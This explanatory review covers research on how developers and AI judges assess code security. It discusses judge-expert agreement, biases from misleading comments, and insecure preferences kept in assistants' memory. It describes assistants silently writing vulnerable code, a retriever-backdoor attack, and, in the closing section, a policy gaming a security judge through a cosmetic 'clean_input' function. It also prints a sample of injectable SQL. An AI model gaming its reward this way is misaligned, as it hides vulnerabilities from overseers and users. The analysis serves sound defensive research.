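Developers may learn more about a program by running it, but a security weakness is seldom visible on the screen. BigCodeArena is a public website where a user types a request and two anonymous models each write a program. The site runs both programs, and the user can try them and edit the code before voting for one, calling a tie or marking both as bad. In *BIGCODEARENA*, Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025) analysed 4,731 votes from conversations in which the code ran and the user had exchanged at least two rounds of messages with the models.

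Running the code is a good way to compare two photo galleries, because their layout is hard to picture from the source. It wouldn't help with the two user lookups, which show the same record until someone types in an attack. Voters could also rate particular qualities. Zhuo and colleagues list correctness, efficiency, explainability, maintainability and interface design, but not security. Many requests were for games, diagrams or visual effects, which may offer little to attack.

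A user who votes for the vulnerable lookup on such a site probably doesn't know about the weakness, so even thousands of similar votes would not show that people like vulnerable code. A judge trained on those votes could still learn to ignore the difference. Zhuo and colleagues found that most language models predicted the votes better when they also received the results of running the code, such as screenshots, but those results would not reveal a weakness like this one either.

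### Choices that developers can see

Developers often choose more secure code when an assistant shows them the alternatives. *HILDE* (Anaya González, Rothkopf and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding assistant that highlights places where the model could have written meaningfully different code. At each place, the developer can open a list of alternatives with a short explanation of each. If the model has used SHA-256 to protect a password, for example, the list may offer scrypt, which makes passwords much harder to guess by trial and error.

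Eighteen people, 16 of them students, each completed two tasks with HiLDe and two with an ordinary assistant built on the same coding model. The researchers asked them to submit code they would feel comfortable adding to a public project, but did not tell them to focus on security. Participants rated their own knowledge of software security at 2.1 out of 5 on average.

Participants' code averaged 2.67 vulnerabilities with HiLDe and 3.89 with the ordinary assistant, a 31% reduction. Participants deliberately replaced insecure code 42 times, and 71% of these replacements happened with HiLDe. One participant said, "I don't really think about the security of my code," but added that seeing the options had encouraged a safer choice.

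The ordinary assistant could also offer up to five complete alternatives, but they were often nearly the same. For the password task, it suggested only SHA-256 without a salt (random data added to each password before hashing), and every solution written with this assistant stored passwords insecurely. Several participants assumed that a pattern that kept appearing in the suggestions was the standard approach. A developer can therefore come to prefer an insecure pattern because the assistant keeps repeating it.

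HiLDe's explanations often said which option was safer, so some participants may have followed the advice, and the experiment does not prove that they judged security well for themselves. Nobody using HiLDe fixed a flaw that let a link inside a permitted folder point to a file outside it. Still, participants readily gave up insecure code when they saw a better option, which suggests they had not preferred the insecure code. With HiLDe, they also took about twice as long to accept a suggestion, 76 seconds instead of 36.

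Confidence predicted security poorly here, as in CodePrefBench. Participants rated their confidence in their solutions at 4.4 out of 5 with HiLDe and 4.5 with the ordinary assistant, although their solutions had more vulnerabilities with the ordinary assistant.

In everyday work, developers often keep code without seeing a safer alternative. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which open-source developers worked with coding agents, assistants that can edit files and run commands. The developers had agreed to share these sessions. The researchers ran Semgrep on the code the developers committed. Commits introduced 0.47 alarms per 1,000 lines when an agent had written at least 99% of the code, 0.15 when people and agents had both written code, and 0.12 when people had written all of it.

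These developers corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in about 46% of their prompts, so they did not accept everything it gave them. But a commit is weak evidence of what a developer prefers, because the developer may not have read every line. The three groups of commits may also have come from different kinds of project, and Semgrep's alarms are often wrong about individual programs.

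Controlled studies have found mixed results on whether AI assistants make people's code less secure. *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans* (Egli and Balebako, 2026) cites one experiment in which people with an assistant wrote less secure code, and another in which novices with an assistant wrote code that worked slightly better and was no less secure.

### When a developer accepts or requests a weaker version

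A developer may choose an insecure program without noticing the weakness, accept a known risk for some benefit, or ask for the less secure version. If these choices are used to train a judge, all three get the same preference label.

Someone who uses SHA-1 to find accidental duplicates in a private photo collection makes an informed trade-off. Nobody has much reason to forge a photo's fingerprint, so the faster method adds little security risk.

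Many trade-offs are less informed than that. One participant in the HiLDe study used the ordinary assistant to write a C program that read a user's name. The assistant offered safer ways to read the input, but the participant accepted code that used `scanf`. This function can write past the end of its allotted memory if the program doesn't limit the length of the input. The participant vaguely remembered hearing that `scanf` was unsafe but decided that "for the purposes of this task, it didn't really matter". That may have been true of the exercise, but the participant did not seem to know what the risk was.

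Developers also ask for weaker settings, often to make testing easier. For example, a program may reject a test server's home-made security certificate, and turning off the certificate check lets it connect. In *Insecure Coding Preferences in Long-Term Memory*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) searched GitHub for text that combined phrases such as "always use" with a disabled certificate check and words such as "debug". They found about 24,300 results but warn that these include duplicates and irrelevant matches, so the number does not show how common such requests are.

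Chen and colleagues then studied what happens when an assistant remembers a request of this kind. They wrote insecure preferences, such as using SHA-1, and explained each one by saying it made debugging easier. They had ChatGPT, Gemini, Qwen and Grok store these preferences in long-term memory, then gave the assistants programming tasks in new sessions without repeating the preference. The stored preferences raised the rate of vulnerable code by 2.7 to 50.3 percentage points, depending on the assistant and the programming language.

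The assistants often gave no warning. On the Python tasks, ChatGPT warned about the risk in 27.6% of its vulnerable answers when the preference was in memory, but in 67.4% when the same preference was in the current request. For Gemini, the figures were 15.2% and 57.5%. ChatGPT mentioned the stored preference in only 2.3% of its answers and Gemini in 10.3%.

The researchers wrote the preferences themselves, so the experiment cannot show how often real developers want such settings. It does show how a deliberate request can later lead a developer to accept an insecure setting unknowingly. A developer may ask to disable a certificate check while testing, forget about it, and then accept the same setting in a program meant for the public. A judge that treated the old request as a current preference would choose the vulnerable version, even though the developer wanted it only for the test server.

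## Do judges agree with security experts?

Developers overlook many weaknesses, so a judge that predicts their choices may be poor at recognising secure code. Security experts should set a higher standard, but the human reviewers in the available comparisons are rarely security specialists. In three checks from 2025 and 2026, the reviewers were two software engineers, two programmers who knew vulnerability analysis, and three master's students. Judges gave the same verdict as the reviewers on roughly three-quarters of individual programs. Two of the checks also included static analysers, which did worse.

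### Two engineers and fifty programs

Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, used a prompted judge to measure security on RiskyPy, a benchmark of 73 Python tasks. The benchmark includes only tasks for which a static analyser, Bandit or Semgrep, flagged a model's solution. The study tested ways to guide a coding model with such warnings, so scoring the results with the same analysers would have been circular. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 (2025), was asked to decide whether a program contained any vulnerability that someone could exploit in the context of the task.

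To check the judge, two software engineers with eight and seven years of experience labelled the same 50 randomly chosen programs. They worked independently and used the judge's definition of "secure". One was much more lenient than the other. This table follows from the published counts:

| | Strict engineer: secure | Strict engineer: not secure | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lenient engineer: secure | 15 | 15 | 30 |
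| Lenient engineer: not secure | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| Total | 17 | 33 | 50 |

The engineers agreed on 15 + 18 = 33 programs, or 66%. Some of that agreement would have happened by luck. Suppose each had handed out labels at random but kept to their own totals, so that the lenient engineer marked 60% secure and the strict one 34%. Both would have said "secure" on 20.4% of programs and "not secure" on 26.4%. Correcting for this luck gives the kappa:

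chance agreement = 0.60 × 0.34 + 0.40 × 0.66 = 0.468

kappa = (0.66 − 0.468) / (1 − 0.468) = 0.361

Correcting for chance agreement matters here because a judge that rejected every program would also agree with the strict engineer on 66% of them, but its kappa would be 0.

Most of the disagreement came from one engineer being stricter than the other. Even if both had ranked the 50 programs in the same order of danger, they rejected different numbers of programs, so they could have agreed on at most 37, with a kappa of 0.51. The strict engineer accepted only two programs that the lenient one rejected. Many of the tasks ask for a program that opens a web address computed while it runs. A strict reviewer could reject such a program because an attacker might supply the address of an internal server, while a lenient one could accept it because the task requires that behaviour.

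The judge marked 29 programs secure, close to the lenient engineer's 30. The next table compares its agreement with each engineer.

| Comparison | Programs | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lenient engineer and strict engineer | 50 | 66.0% | 0.361 |
| Judge and lenient engineer | 50 | 74.0% | 0.463 |
| Judge and strict engineer | 50 | 72.0% | 0.467 |
| Judge and both engineers, where they agreed | 33 | 84.9% | 0.699 |

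The judge agreed with the strict engineer slightly less often (72%), but the kappa for that pair is slightly higher. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, which is lower when two labellers have different totals, so the 72% was further above chance.

### How hard is it to match people who disagree?

Lunghi and colleagues conclude that the judge's labels fall within the range of disagreement between the two engineers. This result is weaker than it may sound, because any yes-or-no verdict on the 17 programs where the engineers disagreed has to match one of them. The judge matched the lenient engineer on nine of these programs and the strict one on eight, which is about the split expected from random guessing.

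The evidence for the judge therefore comes from the 33 undisputed programs. The judge got 28 of them right, and about 25 would have been enough for it to agree with each engineer as often as the engineers agreed with each other. This standard is easier to meet when the two reviewers agree less often.

Fifty programs are also too few to show that the judge is more consistent than a human colleague. The judge agreed with the lenient engineer on nine programs where the strict engineer disagreed, while the strict engineer agreed with the lenient one on five where the judge disagreed. That difference could easily be due to chance. The 84.9% is also uncertain, since the data are consistent with a true rate from about 69% to 93%.

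The judge made five mistakes on the programs that both engineers agreed about. The published kappas imply that it accepted four of the 18 programs both had rejected, which is the more dangerous kind of mistake, and rejected one of the 15 both had accepted. These counts are small, so they are only weak evidence that the judge is lenient.

Lunghi and colleagues describe the two labellers as software engineering experts, which doesn't necessarily make them security specialists. The code-review experiments showed that experienced programmers can miss a vulnerability even when they know there is one. If the labellers and the judge all overlooked the same weakness, the comparison would count that as agreement.

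### A judge and Bandit on the same programs

A second check used reviewers with more relevant knowledge. In *Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied systems that look up example code before writing a program. An attacker can plant vulnerable examples in the collection and tamper with the search so that it finds them. Li and colleagues measured how often the attack led to vulnerable programs by prompting DeepSeek-R1, a general language model, to judge the programs.

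They then drew 100 Python programs that GPT-4o had written under one version of the attack. Two people from outside the team, each with at least four years of programming experience and substantial knowledge of vulnerability analysis, reviewed every program and discussed their disagreements until they agreed. The published rates imply that the reviewers called 52 programs vulnerable and 48 safe.

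| | Vulnerable programs caught | Safe programs accepted | Correct overall | Kappa |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 of 52 (71.2%) | 37 of 48 (77.1%) | 74% | 0.48 |
| Bandit | 11 of 52 (21.2%) | 45 of 48 (93.8%) | 56% | 0.14 |

The last two columns are calculated from the first two. Bandit did little better than a tool that called every program vulnerable, which would have been right on 52. The judge was clearly more useful, but it missed 15 vulnerable programs and raised 11 false alarms, so it disagreed with the reviewers on about one program in four. Li and colleagues nevertheless say that it approximates human-level analysis. Its total of 48 vulnerable programs was close to the reviewers' 52 only because the misses and false alarms nearly cancelled out.

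DeepSeek-R1's kappa of 0.48 is about the same as GPT-5.1's with each engineer, but the standards differ. GPT-5.1 was compared with two people's separate opinions, while DeepSeek-R1 was compared with a single verdict reached after discussion, which should contain fewer errors. The 100 programs also came from one setup, in which requests about files led the system to planted code, so DeepSeek-R1 might do better or worse on ordinary programs.

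### Training a judge on reviewers' labels

*Can You Really Trust Code Copilots?* (Mou, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes VC-Judge, a model trained to agree with human reviewers. It was built to score models on CoV-Eval, a benchmark based on 54 unfinished C and Python programs that cover 18 types of weakness. VC-Judge receives a finished program and the weakness its scenario was designed to provoke, and classifies that weakness as present or absent.

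Mou and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct on 14,952 examples. Three master's students had labelled 216 of the programs used, and another 531 came from an existing set written for the same 54 scenarios. The rest came from BigVul, a large collection of real C and C++ vulnerabilities. Each program appeared in several examples, in which the model had to judge it, name its weakness or, for BigVul programs, repair it. Although the aim was to match human reviewers, BigVul supplied 90% of the examples. Yu and colleagues excluded BigVul from their training data because its vulnerable programs are much longer than its secure ones.

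For the test, students again decided which programs were vulnerable. Three computer science master's students voted on each one, and a PhD student settled cases where all three gave different answers. Mou and colleagues call these students experts. The table shows how often each evaluator agreed with them. The number in brackets is the share of programs the evaluator called safe minus the share the students called safe, in percentage points. A plus sign means the evaluator was too lenient overall.

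| Evaluator | Original scenarios | Harder scenarios | Repaired programs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CodeQL | 63.4% (+34.0) | 71.3% (+37.3) | 55.8% (+36.3) |
| Insecure Code Detector | 58.8% (+40.3) | 73.3% (+25.8) | 57.5% (+38.3) |
| Llama 3 8B before training | 57.4% (+16.7) | 68.3% (+19.2) | 57.9% (+32.1) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.4% (−13.4) | 72.5% (0.0) | 71.7% (−8.3) |
| GPT-4o | 75.0% (−13.0) | 70.8% (−7.9) | 70.4% (+2.1) |
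| VC-Judge | 78.2% (+1.4) | 74.2% (+6.3) | 77.9% (−3.8) |

One of the CodeQL figures must be wrong or come from a different set of programs. If CodeQL's results differ from the students' on 28.7% of programs, the share rated safe can be at most 28.7 points higher with CodeQL, not 37.3.

The percentages are consistent with test sets of 216, 240 and 240 programs, so the errors can be counted. The Insecure Code Detector, the Meta tool from which CodePrefBench's security pairs derive, made 89 errors on the original scenarios, and in 88 of them it classified vulnerable code as safe. On the repaired programs it made 102 errors, 97 of them of the same kind.

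VC-Judge's errors are not as one-sided. On the original scenarios, it accepted 25 programs the students called vulnerable and rejected 22 they called safe. GPT-4o was stricter on those scenarios, accepting 13 programs the students called vulnerable and rejecting 41 they called safe. VC-Judge was somewhat lenient on the harder scenarios and somewhat strict on the repairs.

That balance depends on the prompt. VC-Judge did best when it answered without an explanation. When Mou and colleagues had it analyse the code first, its agreement on the repaired programs fell from 77.9% to 66.3%, and the share it called safe was 23.7 percentage points too high. Adding worked examples to the prompt lowered agreement further, to 60.0%. The larger models were less sensitive to the prompt, perhaps because VC-Judge had been trained to answer in a particular form.

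VC-Judge's advantage over GPT-4o is also smaller than in the main comparison when GPT-4o uses the best of three prompts for each test set. GPT-4o then scored 77.8% on the original scenarios, 70.8% on the harder ones and 76.2% on the repairs, and VC-Judge was ahead by one, eight and four programs respectively. This is still a good result for an 8-billion-parameter model that scored 57.4% on the original scenarios before training.

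Some of VC-Judge's gain may come from having seen similar programs in training. It was trained on many programs written for the original scenarios, and the harder scenarios are variations on those scenarios. Its training set also contained the 477 vulnerable programs that other models had to repair for the third test. The first test used 216 programs, which is also the number of student-labelled programs in the training data. If they are the same programs, the 78.2% partly reflects memorization. A test on unrelated tasks would show how much of its agreement carries over.

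### What specialists add

*A Systematic Evaluation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used security experts to prepare training data, not to check a judge. To build a large collection of secure Python code for models to learn from, three experts, each with more than five years in software security, spent three weeks reviewing and repairing 17,907 snippets that three analysers had flagged as possibly vulnerable.

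With so many snippets, the experts can't have spent long on each one. Even if they split the work and spent eight hours on it every weekday, they had a little over a minute per snippet, including repairs.

Lee and colleagues formally defined a snippet as secure only if all three analysers passed it. An expert who considered an alarm false would still have had to change the code until the alarm stopped. A judge trained on these labels would therefore learn mostly the analysers' standard, even though specialists had handled the code.

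A direct comparison would need several security specialists and a judge to label the same programs, with the specialists working independently and without seeing an analyser's output. It would also need to include how often the specialists agreed with each other before any discussion. Without that figure, if a judge matched the specialists on 75% of programs, readers couldn't tell whether the remaining differences were the judge's mistakes or cases on which specialists themselves disagree.

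### Why some verdicts are easier to agree on

The breadth of the question probably explains much of the variation in agreement. The two RiskyPy engineers looked for any exploitable vulnerability and reached a kappa of 0.36, while Firouzi and Ghafari's reviewers looked for one named weakness and reached 0.94. The studies also used different programs and reviewers, so the gap cannot be attributed entirely to the question.

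Mou and colleagues examined a sample of model-written programs and found that about 8.3% contained a type of weakness other than the one the scenario was meant to provoke. VC-Judge would ignore these other weaknesses by design, and so would reviewers with the same instructions. The judge and the reviewers could therefore agree perfectly on the named weakness and still miss other flaws in about one program in 12.

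Evidence also makes it easier for a judge to agree with experts. The DualGauge judge could consult a record of the attack, but the RiskyPy judge had only the task and the code, so it had to identify a possible attack and determine whether it would succeed.

Even the seemingly simple question of whether a program works is hard to settle by reading the code alone. RiskyPy uses the same GPT-5.1 judge for this question and compares its verdicts with the majority vote of three experts on 30 programs. The judge matched the experts on 25 of them (83.3%). Judging security also requires considering an attacker, and the code often doesn't show who that attacker is or what they can reach.

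Whether reviewers agree can depend on where the weakness is. In the user lookup, the joined query is visible on one line, but whether the program should check who is asking depends on the rest of the application. Two reviewers who both read the code correctly can disagree about that check because they assume different things about the rest of the application.

Coding models show a similar divide when they learn from secure examples. Lee and colleagues report that the best training methods cut SQL and command injection by about 92%, but hardly reduced hard-coded passwords or path traversal, in which a user reaches files outside a permitted folder. Analysers scored the models' code, so the results are not direct evidence about agreement among experts. They suggest that weaknesses with a fixed textual form are easier to learn from examples, and the same may hold for a judge.

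Raters also disagree because some are stricter than others, and having them compare programs can avoid much of this disagreement. The lenient and the strict engineer could have disagreed on whether a program was secure and still agreed on which of two programs was safer. If they disagreed mainly about how safe a program must be to count as secure, people and judges should agree more often on pairs than on single programs. This is a guess, because the RiskyPy experiment did not include comparisons.

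### Ranking models and scoring programs

A judge can rank coding models much as people would and still be wrong about many individual programs. Mou and colleagues found that GPT-4o and VC-Judge ranked models by security in almost the same order as the human labellers did. Yet on the original scenarios, GPT-4o disagreed with the labellers on a quarter of the programs, and the share it called safe was 13 percentage points too low. If it underrates every model by the same amount, the ranking stays the same.

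The error rates that Li and colleagues measured show how this works. Their judge accepted 77.1% of safe programs and 28.8% of vulnerable ones. Suppose that 70% of one model's programs are secure and 60% of another's. The judge would then report:

first model: 0.70 × 77.1% + 0.30 × 28.8% = 62.6%

second model: 0.60 × 77.1% + 0.40 × 28.8% = 57.8%

The gap shrinks from ten points to about five, but the better model still scores higher if enough programs are tested. This ranking is reliable only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on both models. If the first model wrote in an unusual style and the judge accepted only 67% of its secure programs, its score would fall to about 56% and the worse model would rank higher.

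In training, however, the judge rewards individual programs, so its errors do not cancel out. Suppose the model being trained writes one secure and one vulnerable program for the same task, and Li and colleagues' judge scores each separately as acceptable or not. If its errors on the two programs are independent, the secure program would get the higher reward in about 55% of such cases, the vulnerable one would in about 7%, and both would get the same reward in about 39%.

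## What leads a judge to misread the security of code?

A judge reads a program as text, so its verdict can change with things that have no effect on security, such as comments, variable names, the length of the code and the wording of the judge's instructions. Researchers have measured how comments affect security verdicts and have tested whether language models assign a higher probability to vulnerable code than to its repair. Most of the other evidence comes from judges deciding whether programs work correctly, and the same errors could be larger or smaller in security verdicts.

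### Comments and security verdicts

Suppose a programmer leaves a reassuring comment above the vulnerable user lookup:

```python
# input is validated
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'")
```

A judge may accept an SQL query that includes `name` because it trusts a comment that the value has already been checked. If nothing checks `name`, the query is still open to SQL injection. The comment could also be true, because code in another file might allow only letters in names.

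Liu and colleagues tested how ordinary comments affect two of their CodeFavor judges, which they normally train and test on code without comments. The table shows the judges' preference accuracy on the security and correctness pairs of CodePrefBench.

| Starting model | Comments in training | Comments in test | Security | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Mistral Nemo 12B | No | No | 95.2% | 63.0% |
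| Mistral Nemo 12B | No | Yes | 95.7% | 59.1% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | Yes | Yes | 94.7% | 52.1% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | Yes | No | 94.2% | 55.8% |
| Mistral 7B | No | No | 91.8% | 59.5% |
| Mistral 7B | No | Yes | 90.3% | 53.3% |
| Mistral 7B | Yes | Yes | 79.2% | 60.5% |
| Mistral 7B | Yes | No | 80.2% | 63.2% |

Adding comments only at test time barely changed security accuracy. Of the 207 pairs, the larger judge got one more right and the smaller judge got three fewer. Accuracy on correctness fell more, by four and six points.

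After training with comments, the smaller judge got 26 fewer security pairs right, and removing the comments at test time recovered only two. The drop therefore came mainly from what the judge had learned. Comments may have helped it tell winning code from losing code in training, so it learned less about the code itself. However, its accuracy on correctness did not fall. The larger judge got only one fewer security pair right, and two judges are too few to show which result is typical.

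The comments in this test were ordinary, so the results don't show how either judge would respond to a false assurance such as "input is validated". A simple program can remove comments as a precaution, but it removes the true ones too. Losing them hardly mattered on these short programs, but in a large project a comment may be the judge's only clue that another file has already checked the input. Removing comments also leaves misleading names in place, such as a variable called `safe_name` that holds unchecked text.

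### Do models find vulnerable code more natural?

Judges are built on language models trained to predict public code, including a lot of insecure code. If such a model assigns a higher probability to a vulnerable program than to its repaired version, a judge built on it may also favor the vulnerable one.

Melo, Reis and colleagues, in *Do Language Models Prefer Vulnerable Code?*, tested six open coding models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. These were base models, which have had no training in following instructions or judging code. The team gave them 2,516 pairs of code from before and after real security fixes, covering 25 CWEs, and compared the two versions in three ways:

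- the total probability the model gave to the code;
- its perplexity, which measures how surprising the average token is;
- the model's uncertainty about each next token.

Melo and colleagues report a bias towards insecure code in about 92% of cases, counting every pair in which at least one of the three measures favoured the vulnerable version. The separate measures gave conflicting results. Across models, the fixed version had the higher total probability in only 15% to 16% of pairs, but the lower perplexity in 73% to 76%.

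The conflict comes from length. Fixes were on average 71 to 136 tokens longer than the vulnerable code, depending on how the model splits text into tokens, and each extra token lowers the total:

total log-probability = −(number of tokens) × ln(perplexity)

Suppose a vulnerable passage has 200 tokens with an average log-probability of −1.6, for a total of −320. Its fix has 275 tokens with an average of −1.4, for a total of −385. The fix's tokens are easier to predict on average, but its total is lower because it is longer.

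In about 60% of the pairs, the fix had lower perplexity and lower uncertainty but also a lower total probability. By the formula, this can happen only when the fix is longer. Melo and colleagues argue that length does not explain their result, because how much the lengths differed barely predicted which version was more probable. But the formula still implies that, at equal length, the fix would have been more probable in all of those pairs. The vulnerable version did better on all three measures in only about 14% of pairs.

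Code length cannot explain every misjudgment. One fix in NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, moved a size check ahead of code that depended on it. Both versions have about 187 tokens, based on the published figures, yet one model, DeepSeek-Coder, assigned the vulnerable version roughly 135 times the probability of the fixed one.

How much this affects a judge depends on how it reaches a verdict. A CodeFavor classifier compares the probabilities of two single letters, so program length does not directly penalise either side. The strongest prompted judges picked nearly every secure version in CodePrefBench, so a model can recognise a weakness even if it is familiar with vulnerable code.

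The risk is more direct when a developer selects programs by the coding model's own probabilities, as in the baseline that SecCodePRM outperformed. If the method adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens, it will tend to reject a fix that adds a check, because the check makes the program longer. Averaging per token removes this penalty without extra computation, but it can favour programs padded with predictable code.

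### False assurances in correctness tests

In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) measured whether comments and other superficial changes affect verdicts on correctness. For each of five programming languages, they took 200 problems from beginners' programming contests, with one correct and one incorrect solution to each. They removed all comments, then made one change at a time without altering the program's behaviour. Six models judged whether each program was correct.

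The table shows the results for three of the judges on Python. Each pair of numbers gives the percentage of correct programs that the judge accepted, followed by the percentage of incorrect programs that it accepted.

| Change to the program | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 85 / 37 | 64 / 19 | 49 / 17 |
| Comment: "correct code" | 92 / 49 | 83 / 35 | 83 / 42 |
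| Comment implying an expert author | 85 / 39 | 63 / 19 | 46 / 17 |
| Comment implying a beginner | 80 / 29 | 53 / 13 | 50 / 15 |
| Comments describing the wrong task | 61 / 18 | 49 / 15 | 25 / 7 |
| Variables renamed to 24 random letters | 87 / 45 | 73 / 31 | 50 / 18 |
| One unused function added | 78 / 33 | 61 / 20 | 44 / 17 |

The comment "correct code" had a much larger effect than a suggestion of expertise. It made every judge accept more programs, both correct and incorrect. Llama accepted 25 percentage points more of the incorrect programs and 34 points more of the correct ones, so its overall accuracy rose slightly. GPT-4o's overall accuracy fell by only about two points. The comment mostly made the judges more lenient and had little effect on their ability to tell correct programs from incorrect ones.

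A security judge that scores one program at a time could become more lenient in the same way when it reads the comment "input is validated". If the effect were as large as it was for GPT-4o, the judge would accept 12 more of every 100 vulnerable programs. If the judge were comparing two versions, the comment would matter most when only the vulnerable one had it.

Misleading comments can also make a judge too strict. When the comments described a different task, GPT-4o's acceptance rate for correct Python programs fell by 24 points. Similarly, a judge might reject code that was fixed with a parameterised query because nobody deleted an old comment such as "TODO: fix SQL injection".

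Removing comments deals with four of the six changes, but names and unused code need other remedies. Replacing every name with a neutral one may introduce a new bias. When Moon and colleagues varied the length of random names, Gemini 2.0 Flash became more lenient once names reached two characters, and more so as they grew longer. A tool could delete functions that nothing calls, but in an incomplete project it might delete one that another file needs.

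A single unused function had no consistent effect across judges and languages, but with eight unused functions, Gemini accepted 53% of the incorrect Python programs instead of 37%. A preference for longer code could raise a judge's security score for the wrong reason, because the security fixes that Melo and colleagues collected were usually longer than the code they replaced. Such a judge might choose correctly when the fix adds a check but fail when the safer version is shorter. Testing it on pairs of equal length would help expose this preference.

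Moon and colleagues also had Gemini write test cases before judging the Python programs. This reduced the effect of "correct code" on incorrect programs from 12 points to seven, but average accuracy on the unaltered programs fell from 71.6% to 66.8%. To judge security, the model would have to think of attacks instead of ordinary tests, which may be harder.

### Hints in the judge's instructions

A judge's instructions can mislead it even when the programs stay the same. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) had judges choose the better of two candidates in tasks that involved writing code, repairing code or writing unit tests. They kept the candidates fixed and varied the prompt, for example by changing the candidates' order, hinting at an author's authority or describing one candidate as a refined version. These tasks concern correctness or general code quality.

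Accuracy rose when a hint favoured the right answer and often fell sharply when it favoured the wrong one. An irrelevant distraction also reduced the accuracy of a GPT-based judge on unit tests from 77.5% to 62.5%. These effects sometimes changed which coding model ranked higher.

The same problem could arise in a tool that repairs vulnerabilities. If its prompt labels two programs "original" and "patched", the judge may choose the patched one without checking whether the patch works. Neutral labels avoid this with little effort, although they hide which program came first.

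A judge may also favour whichever program it reads first. Zhao and colleagues recommend running each comparison in both orders to control for this. This doubles the number of calls, so comparing every pair among ten programs takes 90 calls instead of 45. If the two verdicts conflict, the developer can treat the pair as a tie. Swapping the order does not remove the effect of a misleading comment, because the comment moves with its program.

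Some judges fail to give a usable answer. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the small coding model Qwen2.5-Coder-3B returned a verdict in the required format for about 99% of inputs, while a general-purpose Qwen model did so for only about 44%. The general-purpose model often kept writing until it reached the length limit. Reporting accuracy only on usable answers would hide this failure.

### Rejecting code that has no fault

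Judges can also report faults that don't exist. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, tested five models on more than 700 Python tasks, each with a correct and a buggy solution. The models had to decide from the code alone whether it met the written requirements, so this experiment also measured correctness.

Jin and Chen compared three prompts. The first asked only for a yes-or-no verdict, the second also asked for an explanation, and the third added a request to repair any code the model rejected. The models often rejected correct solutions, and did so more often with the more detailed prompts. Asking for a repair may suggest to the model that the code is faulty. Jin and Chen also warn that models can infer requirements that do not exist or treat a departure from good style as a failure.

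A judge may mistake a harmless call for a dangerous one because their names are similar. Python's `eval` runs text as code, which is dangerous if the text comes from a visitor. `ast.literal_eval` reads only plain values, such as numbers and lists, and does not run code. Replacing `eval` with `ast.literal_eval` is therefore a sensible repair when the program needs only plain values. A judge that reacts to the name might flag both versions and give the repair no credit.

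Security judges raise many false alarms, as their results on PrimeVul showed, but those results do not show how many come from such resemblances. Asking a judge for an explanation can make it more lenient rather than stricter, as happened with VC-Judge on repaired programs.

Naming the suspected weakness reduced the SecCoderX judge's false alarms, and it may help here too. A judge told to look for code injection can check whether a visitor's text ever runs as code, and `ast.literal_eval` doesn't run it. But someone has to know which weakness to name, and the judge may overlook others.

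Jin and Chen propose testing the judge's objection by running the code. When a judge rejects a program and writes a repair, their filter runs both versions against the available tests and some additional ones. If the original passes, the objection is probably unfounded. For security, the tests would have to include an attack on the supposed weakness, so the filter would need the exploit tests and working installation that using a judge is meant to make unnecessary.

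### Reward models and altered programs

People can deliberately exploit a judge's errors to get bad code accepted, and a policy can learn to exploit them during training. Paul and colleagues therefore tested whether their Themis-RM reward models still prefer the correct program after changes designed to mislead a judge. They used pairs of correct and incorrect programs in C++, Java and Python, so the results cover only correctness, not security or Themis-RM's three other criteria.

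In a second test, also on correctness, the reward models ranked 40 solutions to each programming-contest problem. The score, Hits@10, measures how well a model's top ten capture fully correct solutions. The table gives averages over the three languages for the altered pairs and the ranking test. The ordinary pairs are the correctness pairs in Themis-CodeRewardBench.

| Reward model | Ordinary pairs | Altered pairs | Hits@10 |
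|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Themis-RM-32B | 94.3% | 82.2% | 97.9% |
| Themis-RM-8B | 91.8% | 73.4% | 95.4% |
| CodeScaler-8B | 87.4% | 73.5% | 95.3% |
| Themis-RM-0.6B | 77.0% | 52.1% | 85.1% |
| Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 88.8% | 60.5% | 74.5% |
| Athene-RM-70B | 87.7% | 53.4% | 27.3% |

The largest Themis-RM model did best on the altered pairs, but it still chose the wrong program in almost one in five. The ordinary and altered pairs contain different programs, so the alterations may not explain the whole drop. CodeScaler-8B, which specialises in correctness, matched the Themis-RM model of the same size.

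Athene-RM-70B did well on ordinary pairs and was the best of the existing reward models on security pairs, but it was close to chance on altered pairs and poor at ranking many solutions. A high score on ordinary pairs is therefore weak evidence that a judge will do well on altered programs or long lists. The smallest Themis-RM shows a similar contrast, with 87.7% on ordinary security pairs but only 52.1% on altered correctness pairs. Because the criteria differ, these figures do not show how far its accuracy would fall on security pairs altered in the same way.

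## What happens when a security judge supplies the training reward?

A judge with a tolerable error rate can still be a poor source of reward, because training makes the policy more likely to write whatever scored well. If the judge accepts some kind of vulnerable code, the policy writes more of it, and the judge's error rate rises even though the judge has not changed.

Suppose a policy writes ten versions of the user lookup, all of which join the visitor's text to the SQL command. The judge rejects nine. The tenth first passes the text through a function called `clean_input`, which only removes spaces, and the judge accepts it. If the reward is 2 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, the group's average is 0.2. GRPO, the algorithm that compares each attempt with its group's average, then makes the tenth version more likely and the other nine less likely. After enough groups like this one,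 most lookups would call `clean_input`, and the judge would accept them although all are open to SQL injection.

### Bias and noise in a score

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, split a judge's score into three parts:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

Noise in the judge's scores is error without a pattern, so it slows training but averages out over many programs. Bias is the judge's consistent overrating or underrating of some feature, such as a reassuring function name, and scoring more programs does not remove it. Reward hacking occurs when training raises the average bias while true quality stays level or falls.

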